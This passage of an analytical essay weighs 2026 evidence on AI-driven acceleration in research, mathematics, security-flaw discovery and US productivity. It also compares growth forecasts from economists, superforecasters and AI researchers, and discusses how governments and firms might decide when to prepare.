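If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should follow a steeper but straight line until the gains from that training run out. If AI's help caused most of it, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. One year of scores is too little to tell the two explanations apart, and METR's case for AI's role depends partly on evidence that it could not publish.

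### Automating tasks and speeding up progress

Figures on how much of a company's work AI does are even harder to interpret. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks may not speed up progress if the bottleneck is something else, such as good judgement about which experiments to run.

Computer code is the clearest example. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, warned that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. In all of Kwa's models, which assume the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions. Even if each researcher's output had doubled, the company's rate of progress would less than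 double if computing power became the bottleneck.

Experts already disagreed before the recent acceleration about whether automated research would rapidly speed up AI progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect it to and others who see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Narayanan's objection is strong against counts of code but weaker against AECI, which measures the models the research produces. If those models really are improving twice as fast, something has sped up progress, whatever share of the work AI does. But better scores on well-specified tasks don't necessarily mean more useful results outside the laboratory.

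### Software flaws, theorems and algorithms

Discoveries are a test of AI's usefulness that doesn't depend on benchmarks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records up to August 2026 and looked for changes in slope around the start of that year. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

Reports of security flaws in software rose the most:

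| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, encryption | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL, data transfer | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox, web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

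Flaws credited to AI account for much of the rise in the two smaller projects but little of it in Firefox and Microsoft. The rest may come from people who used AI without saying so, or who searched harder by ordinary means because they feared AI-driven attacks. The count also overstates the practical change, since the most serious categories of flaw generally rose less. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of flaws known to have been exploited by attackers rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while all reported flaws rose by 45%. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so that gap may narrow.

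METR thought progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but the change was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of open problems are a better measure, though most are short. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 problems, of which people solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. By August 2026, researchers and AI systems had answered two more and part of a third.

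METR tracked seven optimisation records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of commercial planning software, and none clearly accelerated. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on the same hardware, with no visible change in 2026. In a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not unusual compared with past improvements in the contest.

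Optimisation is the closest public equivalent to the algorithmic progress that drives AI, so the lack of acceleration there is evidence against a strong research loop. One of the seven records comes from nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly. AI made five contributions to it, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. According to The Decoder, METR also estimated that AI agents could spend a few thousand dollars at most on such work before people became the cheaper option. By comparison, about $250,000 of human effort had gone into the contest. These tests didn't include the newest models. AI companies also have good reasons to keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public models help with developing new AI.

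METR lists several possible reasons for the differences between fields, including how much people spend on AI, how hard the problems are for AI, and how much the public gets to see. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because a program's speed is as easy to check as a proof. The backlog of undiscovered flaws and unsolved problems may matter more, because it builds up over decades and a capable new AI system can work through much of it at once. Optimisation records have no such backlog, because each improvement has to beat a program that experts have already tuned.

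### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The mathematics results went much further after August. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing time, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

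The best count so far is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. That is an annual rate of 64, which is 16 times the previous single-year record of four and at least 68 times the 1992–2025 average.

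The change is large enough to be clear without a statistical test. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's solutions, compared with a quarter of human solutions in the past decade, so the change isn't confined to an easy type of result. The exact multiple is less certain, because papers may mention a problem less after it is solved, and the ranking would then leave out some older successes. The timing also depends on when companies publish, since OpenAI released hundreds of results on one day.

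The faster pace has lasted only months, so it is too early to tell whether this is a hockey stick. That pace can't continue on this list, because at 32 problems every six months AI would solve the remaining 68 in about 13 months. If AI instead solved 32% of the remaining problems in each half-year, the counts would be 32, 22, 15 and 10, a steep decline despite a constant success rate. The remaining problems are probably harder, which would make the decline steeper. The total solved from a fixed list therefore always follows an S-curve, and can't show whether AI's ability to do mathematics is still accelerating.

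Good new math problems may be scarce. The mathematician Tao (2026) argues that people are now using up fruitful open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as what a very distant digit of pi is, but most of them teach nothing.

Mathematics has so far had a very large burst of progress, which could become either a level jump or a lasting rise. In a level jump, AI would solve the problems it can, and then progress would continue only as fast as the models improve. For a lasting rise, AI would also have to help find new questions worth answering and build on its own results. A better measure would be how quickly AI solves newly posed problems of similar importance, but there is no long record of this yet.

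### US productivity

If AI were already transforming the economy, output per hour should be rising faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on productivity appear small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the increase came before the current AI tools could have spread, so they attribute it mainly to other causes. Effects on employment also look small and mixed.

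AI's effects are easier to see in spending and prices. Investment in data centres has risen sharply, and the prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to increase overall inflation. AI use is growing quickly among consumers and firms, but most firms use it lightly or not at all.

Revenue has accelerated as well. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in one quarter. As Anthropic's share of the industry's revenue grows, the industry's growth rate moves towards Anthropic's, even if neither Anthropic nor its rivals speed up. Todd therefore leaves open whether AI revenue as a whole has accelerated for good. Some of the revenue may also come from firms paying for tools that have not yet made them more productive.

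Carollo and colleagues still consider large and persistent effects from AI likely, though their size and timing are uncertain. They think AI has the features of technologies that raised productivity for many years: it spreads widely, leads to related inventions and keeps improving. Their evidence counts against a transformation having already happened, but is much less informative about whether one will happen in the next decade.

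### Why all three findings can be true

The three kinds of evidence cover different tasks. The clearest gains in ability and the largest speedups in discovery are both in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Most of the economy consists of other work, much of it physical, hard to check or dependent on other people. In the weak-link models, that work limits total output.

Many discoveries also have no immediate economic value. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results that OpenAI released in October. Aaronson expects some to become useful once people understand the ideas in them, as has often happened with mathematics. That could take years, unless AI also does the work of understanding and applying them.

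The dates differ too. Anthropic's measured speed-up began in October 2025, and the main wave of mathematical results came a year later. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so their data could not have included most of what has happened since, even if firms had adopted every new model immediately.

Productivity figures are too noisy to show a modest effect quickly. Suppose AI made tasks that account for 5% of all costs 30% faster. Output would rise by a little over 1%, adding about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth if the gain took two years. Quarterly productivity growth varies so much that an average over eight quarters has a standard error of about 1.4 points, more than twice the effect. An extra 10 points a year would stand out even in figures this noisy, and no such jump has appeared, so explosive growth has clearly not begun.

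## Forecasts by economists, superforecasters and AI researchers

Productivity figures can't yet show whether AI will speed up economic growth, so much of the debate is about what well-informed people expect. Their estimates of the chance of very fast growth differ by a factor of ten, and long arguments have not narrowed the gap. In November 2026 several prominent forecasters made large revisions to their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but these are separate from forecasts of economic growth.

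### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with a proven record on short-range questions. The experts came from several fields, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so only some specialised in AI.

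The median superforecaster gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. Growth of 15% is over three times the average rate during the fastest doubling of world output so far. These forecasts are reported in Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years.

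The institute had designed the tournament to encourage agreement. Participants explained their reasoning and read one another's arguments. They could earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which is hard to do without understanding its best arguments. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' median was still 25%.

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, each spent between 20 and 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them well enough to satisfy the people who held them. Their forecasts did not converge either.

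The growth question is an imperfect test of hockey-stick growth. A single year of 15% growth would count, even if it were a rebound from a catastrophe, but a permanent rise to 10% growth would not.

### Fourteen growth forecasts

A similar gap appears in published estimates of AI's economic effects. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 of them, including these:

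| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | AI profitably takes over 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | No new products or tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7–1.3 | In the upper range, AI resembles electricity or computers |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI does no outdoor or physical work |
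| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 | Spending on computing power may pass 10% of world output |

The last two figures are total growth rates, so the extra growth is slightly lower. Twelve of the 14 forecasts are 2.8 points or lower, and the other two are at least 18.

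The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest, and it shows how much these forecasts depend on their assumptions. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of American tasks that AI could affect and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In his estimate, AI cuts the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27%. Since labour makes up only a little over half of total costs, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade. Even if AI did those tasks for free, the gain would be only a few per cent over ten years, so no plausible change to the savings would produce explosive growth.

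The two highest figures come from models in which AI eventually does nearly everything. Anton Korinek co-wrote both the 2.8-point and the 18% forecast, so the gap between them reflects a different assumption about AI rather than a different kind of author. Not every figure is a prediction. Ege Erdil, the GATE model's lead author, told Cunningham's readers that he did not expect 30% growth over the next ten years.

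A survey of individuals also found less disagreement between professions than the collection suggests. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper, compares academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts. When surveyed, the typical AI company employee did not expect explosive growth, though that view may be common among AI's best-known commentators.

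### Why the arguments changed so few minds

The Asterisk Magazine essay attributes the lack of convergence to weak arguments on both sides. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives people who disagree about those assumptions little reason to converge. The author thinks most people's expectations come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

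Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the starting odds of explosive growth by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it were not.

| Strength of the evidence | Starting from 5% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 34% | 77% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% |

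Weak evidence leaves the two forecasters' estimates far apart, and only very strong evidence brings them close together. The essay acknowledges that this explanation is partly circular if a weak argument is defined as one that fails to persuade.

It also doesn't fully fit the tournament results. Two people who agree about what the evidence means should change their forecasts in the same direction, whatever they believed at first. The superforecasters roughly halved their odds, as if they had seen evidence twice as likely in a world without explosive growth as in a world with it, while the AI experts did not change theirs. So the groups either interpreted the same arguments differently or responded to something else, such as the opinions of their own colleagues.

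Other explanations point to particular assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes most of the dispute to economists' view that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions whose predictions researchers can already test. If that is right, better data should eventually resolve the disagreement, even though debate has not.

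### Base rates and mechanisms as starting points

A sceptic can estimate the chance of a lasting acceleration from the record of the United States, which has gone about 15 decades without one. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for events that have never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record. The chance for the next decade is then 1 in 17, or about 6%. This includes any lasting acceleration, even a rise in annual growth from 2% to 3%, so explosive growth should be much less likely.

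World history is a less clear guide. Two accelerations in 10,000 years imply about a 1.5% chance of another in the 78 years from the tournament to 2100. Two accelerations in 15 doublings of output imply about a 40% chance, if output keeps doubling every 20 years. The superforecasters' 2.5% is close to the first figure, and the AI experts' 25% lies between the two. The groups may not have reasoned this way, but the choice between counting years and counting doublings is enough to produce a gap as wide as theirs.

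People who expect an explosion usually start from a mechanism instead: once machines can do nearly all work, an economy can use its output to produce more workers. A forecaster can combine this with a base rate:

P = qg + (1 − q)b

Here q is the chance that AI becomes able to do nearly all work cheaply before the deadline, g is the chance that explosive growth then follows in time, and b is the base rate that applies if AI does not reach that point. If b is 1%, P is 25.5% when q and g are both 50%, and 2.8% when q is 20% and g is 10%. These results are close to the two medians in the tournament, and the base rate contributes less than one percentage point to each.

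A mechanism should therefore replace the base rate only to the extent that there is evidence for q and g. The steady growth of frontier economies is good evidence about b but little evidence about g, because none of those economies had machines that could do everyone's job. Past technologies are relevant to q, because many of them automated a great deal of work and each still left plenty for people to do.

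AI's rapid progress since 2022 has given us much more evidence about q. The evidence about g still consists mostly of economic models, so someone could reasonably raise q a lot after the events of 2026 and leave g where it was.

### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters gave the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

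The experts did better on those averages, but the averages include only advances that happened. Anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would do well, so a fair comparison also needs the predicted advances that did not happen.

Later forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

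Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

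Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. It described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. This is still a good result for a scenario that many readers considered extreme.

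Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that such forecasters have done much better on technology than on anything else. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI agents, chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, and the approximate size of 2024's largest training run. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, but neither happened to the extent he expected. Nardo doubts that methods that work for technical trends will work for politics or the economy. Most of the failures Nardo lists are political or cultural, so they are only indirect evidence about growth forecasts.

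No forecaster can have a track record on explosive growth in a modern economy, because it has never happened. If the chance is the same every year, the AI experts' forecast of 25% by 2100 works out to about 0.4% a year, and the superforecasters' 2.5% to about 0.03%. The four years since the tournament, all without 15% growth, therefore shift the odds between the two forecasts by only about 1%. If growth never reached 15% by 2100, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by only 1.3 to 1, while a single year of such growth would favour the AI experts by 10 to 1.

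Forecasters have a poor record on smaller accelerations. The predictors that Hausmann and colleagues tested hardly helped to forecast national take-offs, and most economists accepted the American productivity pickup of the 1990s only about five years after it began. Moll and Imas's bet on growth through 2033 is one of the few current output forecasts whose outcome will be known soon.

### The revisions of November 2026

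The AI Futures Project tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

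Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
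| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same year or so of data from one company. The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall pace puts AI's own contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. A figure at the lower end would have been much less surprising.

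The group had already brought its forecasts forward twice in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made a further small change in August. Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Several revisions in the same direction can therefore be a sign that they are reacting too slowly, though three are too few to be sure.

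*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the wider reaction to METR's report, arguing that many people were late to accept what AI companies had been describing for months. But Mowshowitz also thinks some have overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and he changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. He accepts that AI is better at proving theorems than at finding new questions, but argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Companies there mostly want methods that work,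 and he thinks an AI system can find them by steadily trying ideas from neighbouring fields.

METR found no clear acceleration in public optimisation records. This counts against this analogy, because researchers working on those problems also want whatever works. But those tests did not include the newest models.

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A single date can leave out wide disagreement within a group. In an earlier reply to a reader, Sentinel listed its forecasters' individual medians as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

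Erdil, who helped make the case for explosive growth in 2023 and now works at Google DeepMind, still gives a relatively late median date for full automation, 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of an explosion driven by software alone within three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil does not think the evidence is strong enough to expect AI to keep finding large improvements without more computing power or real-world data.

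### From capability to output

Forecasts of AI's abilities concern q in the formula above. A forecast of output also depends on g and on a delay. Mowshowitz separates the time until AI has a given ability from the time until it affects the physical world. Erdil has forecast both, but at different times. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median of about 2055 to 2060 for US growth above 5% a year. The 15 to 20 years between that and his date for full automation can't be read as an estimate of the delay, because he may have changed his view of both.

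The 2026 survey is more useful because it asked about growth if AI advances very quickly and outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's forecast that, in this scenario, US growth would be 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, and there would be roughly 10 million fewer jobs.

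An extra 1.1 percentage points of annual growth for 25 years would leave output 31% higher. That is about the gain the weak-link formula gives, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if AI makes a quarter of tasks, measured by cost, almost free and leaves the rest unchanged. So the forecast is consistent with both rapid AI progress and persistent bottlenecks. It doesn't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth, which assumes that AI can do most or all human work.

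It also means that the November revisions would have little effect on a typical economist's growth forecast. Suppose an economist expects growth of 3.5% with rapid AI progress and 2.3% without it. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 60% would raise expected growth only from about 2.5% to 3.0%. An economist who accepted every new date for superhuman AI could still consider explosive growth unlikely.

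Some people who moved their dates also see large gaps in what AI can do now. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that current models could already automate all white-collar work, because they can't learn on the job as people do. He expects faster AI research to remove this limit. We should know within a few years whether it does, but growth would probably take longer to respond. If superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027 and the economy was still growing 2 or 3% a year in the mid-2030s, that would be strong evidence for the economists' view of bottlenecks. The dispute about g would remain open if such AI researchers failed to arrive.

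## When to plan for an acceleration

Governments and companies have to decide how to prepare before economists settle the dispute over bottlenecks. They may have good reason to plan for an acceleration even if they think one is unlikely, depending on what preparation costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The decision rule

Preparation is worth its cost when

p × L × f > C

Preparing for a harmful event is worthwhile if p × L × f > C, where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, f is the share of that loss that preparation averts, and C is the cost of preparing. Suppose a country with a yearly output of $1 trillion can spend 0.5% of it to avert half of a loss worth 20%. The country spends $5 billion whether or not the event happens and saves $100 billion if it does, so preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above 5%.

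The two medians from the 2022 tournament, 2.5% and 25%, are on opposite sides of that threshold, but neither can be used directly as p. They are chances of very fast growth, which usually makes people richer. p is the chance of an acceleration that does harm, for example because people lose jobs faster than they can find new ones, or because attackers get powerful AI before defenders are ready. If an acceleration had a 25% chance and one in five did this much damage, p would be 5%.

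The break-even probability also depends on how long the protection and the loss last. If protection costs 0.5% of output a year for ten years, the total cost is 5% of a year's output and the break-even probability for the decade rises to 50%. If the 20% loss would last for five years instead of one, the saving is five times as large and the break-even probability falls back to 10%.

Large losses also hurt more than their size in money suggests, because people give up luxuries before necessities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an analysis of whether AI's benefits justify the risk of human extinction, uses a standard formula for this aversion to risk. With the level of risk aversion that the paper treats as realistic, the threshold in the original example falls from 5% to about 4%.

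### Warning time, reversibility and new information

A planner can also wait for a warning and prepare then. The warning here is the alarm from the earlier statistical example, which catches 80% of accelerations and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases. The table shows the expected net gain from each choice, as a percentage of a year's output.

| Probability of the loss | Prepare now | Wait for the alarm, finish in time | Wait for the alarm, finish only a third in time |
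|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the alarm goes off 13.5% of the time, so waiting for it cuts the expected cost from 0.5% of output to about 0.07%. In the second row, waiting is the best choice if preparation is quick and the worst if it is slow. At 25%, preparing now is always the best choice, because the alarm misses a fifth of accelerations and preparation costs little compared with the expected loss.

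How much warning planners would get of an AI-driven acceleration depends on what they watch. GDP figures would reveal an acceleration quickly only if it were very large. Measures of AI capability should move earlier, though they are a weaker guide to economic harm.

Some preparation can safely wait even when warning is short. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people could leave to superintelligent AI, if it is aligned with their interests. People would still need to prepare for challenges that arise before such help is available, and to act on opportunities that close early. For example, rival countries might need to negotiate an agreement early, since it may be easier to reach before one of them has a clear lead.

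A planner needs less evidence for a commitment that can be reversed. If the country in the example could recover half its spending when no acceleration came, its threshold would fall from 5% to about 2.6%. An irreversible commitment requires more evidence because the planner can't change it in response to anything learned later.

### Fibre for traffic that never came

In April 1998 a US Commerce Department paper repeated an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which is about 12.5-fold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, corrected the claim in November 2000. His paper *Internet growth* put actual growth at about 100% a year, which was still unprecedented. Over four years, traffic grows about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days and 16-fold if it doubles every year.

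Telecom firms built far more than even the lower rate required. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of fibre in US long-distance networks grew fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, but demand grew only about fourfold.

Demand grew by less than 16-fold because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997, the internet used about 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Private business lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, while voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total demand would grow fourfold in four years, as it did. Planners had assumed a growth rate that was much too high and mistakenly applied it to the whole network.

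Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) wrote in *Growth of the Internet* that the telecom crash of 2000 came when investors realised that the capacity already built and under construction greatly exceeded traffic.

A careful planner could have doubted the claim before then. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth myths* that nobody had produced hard data to support it. He later examined where the claim came from in a message to a mailing list for network operators, *off-topic*. Nearly all of UUNET's claims between 1998 and 2000 seem to have been about the capacity of its network, which was growing very fast. At the end of 2000, UUNET's Mike O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, the share of capacity in use falls by three-quarters every year.

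Each carrier could also measure its own traffic, but if that traffic only doubled in a year, managers might have concluded that they were losing customers to faster-growing rivals. Reliable figures for the whole industry would have been very valuable and would have cost almost nothing compared with the fibre.

### Solar forecasts that stayed flat

Energy forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes an influential annual report, the *World Energy Outlook*. The editions from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015, but it added 50, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) by Unearthed, a news outlet run by Greenpeace.

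The IEA kept correcting the starting point of its projections but not the trend. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, where each new projection starts at the latest actual figure and then stays flat. The same happened with renewables as a whole. The IEA expected annual capacity additions to fall from a record 153 gigawatts in 2015 to 148 in 2016, 134 in 2017 and 131 in 2018, as the climate news site Carbon Brief reported, but actual additions kept rising.

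These figures came from scenarios based on assumptions about government policy, so the agency could say they were not forecasts. But a review of the reports since 1993 found that even the most optimistic scenarios vastly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

The forecasters' flat projections assumed that solar growth would slow, because adding the same amount of power every year lowers the percentage growth of total capacity. The existing growth continued instead, so strictly speaking the forecasters did not miss a hockey stick. Exponential growth can badly surprise a planner even if it never speeds up.

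The agency had enough information to do better. Unearthed counted at least 15 annual outlooks in a row with the same error. If each outlook had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the rest, the chance of even five straight misses in that direction would have been only about 3%. The errors weren't independent, but they were a clear reason to change the method. Solar panels had also been getting steadily cheaper, which encouraged more installations.

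The economics blogger Noah Smith says Ramez Naam had predicted the solar boom by 2011. But one successful forecaster picked out afterwards is weak evidence that the boom was predictable. Naam now doubts that AI is close to an intelligence explosion.

The IEA eventually raised its forecasts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency's forecast of wind and solar additions for 2021 rose by nearly 40% within a year, partly because the pandemic had done less damage than the agency expected.

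In both cases, the record of recent growth was a better guide than the official number. Internet traffic was doubling every year, not every 100 days, and solar installations were still growing.

### Bets, insurance and triggers

Preparing for an acceleration can mean three different policies. A bet makes money if the acceleration comes and loses much of the stake if it doesn't. Insurance costs a limited amount and reduces the damage if things go badly, whichever outcome is most likely. With a trigger, the planner decides in advance what to do if a particular measurement passes a set level, and spends little until then.

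A telecom firm in 1998 could have bet on the 100-day claim by building a network for it. It could have insured by laying spare ducts wherever it was already digging, so adding fibre later would be cheap. Or it could have set a trigger and ordered new equipment only when measured traffic filled, say, 60% of its capacity.

The policies make sense at different probabilities of an acceleration. A bet that returns four times the stake if the acceleration comes, and nothing otherwise, breaks even at a probability of 25%. The insurance in the earlier example breaks even at 5%. A trigger can make sense at even lower probabilities, but it fails if the measurement is unreliable, the response takes longer than the warning allows, or the people in charge don't act.

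### RAND's strategy of keeping options open

In September 2026, the think tank RAND proposed a plan for the United States, called "Freedom of Action", that combines insurance and triggers. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 473* that the central idea is to spend money now to preserve options, because nobody knows which strategy will turn out best.

RAND sets out seven possible strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global halt, and leaving safety to markets and competition. The choice between them depends on five uncertainties:

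- how close AI is to becoming so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist in a stable way
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad.

If danger is close, for example, RAND favours buying time and building defences. If it is distant, the case for faster development is stronger.

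The proposed spending includes tools to track frontier AI and the computing power behind it, technology to verify international agreements, and "break-glass" plans for crises. Some options, such as verification, need early spending. If a government learns in 2028 that its rivals would accept a halt, it can't use that opening unless someone has already worked out how to check compliance.

Other RAND work is closer to pure insurance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. According to a July 2026 RAND paper, the ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents mainly protects profits and competitive positions in good futures, but could determine whether organisations or even states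 survive in bad ones. This is better than ordinary insurance because it brings some benefit even if the disaster never happens. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, likewise recommend starting with "no-regret steps".

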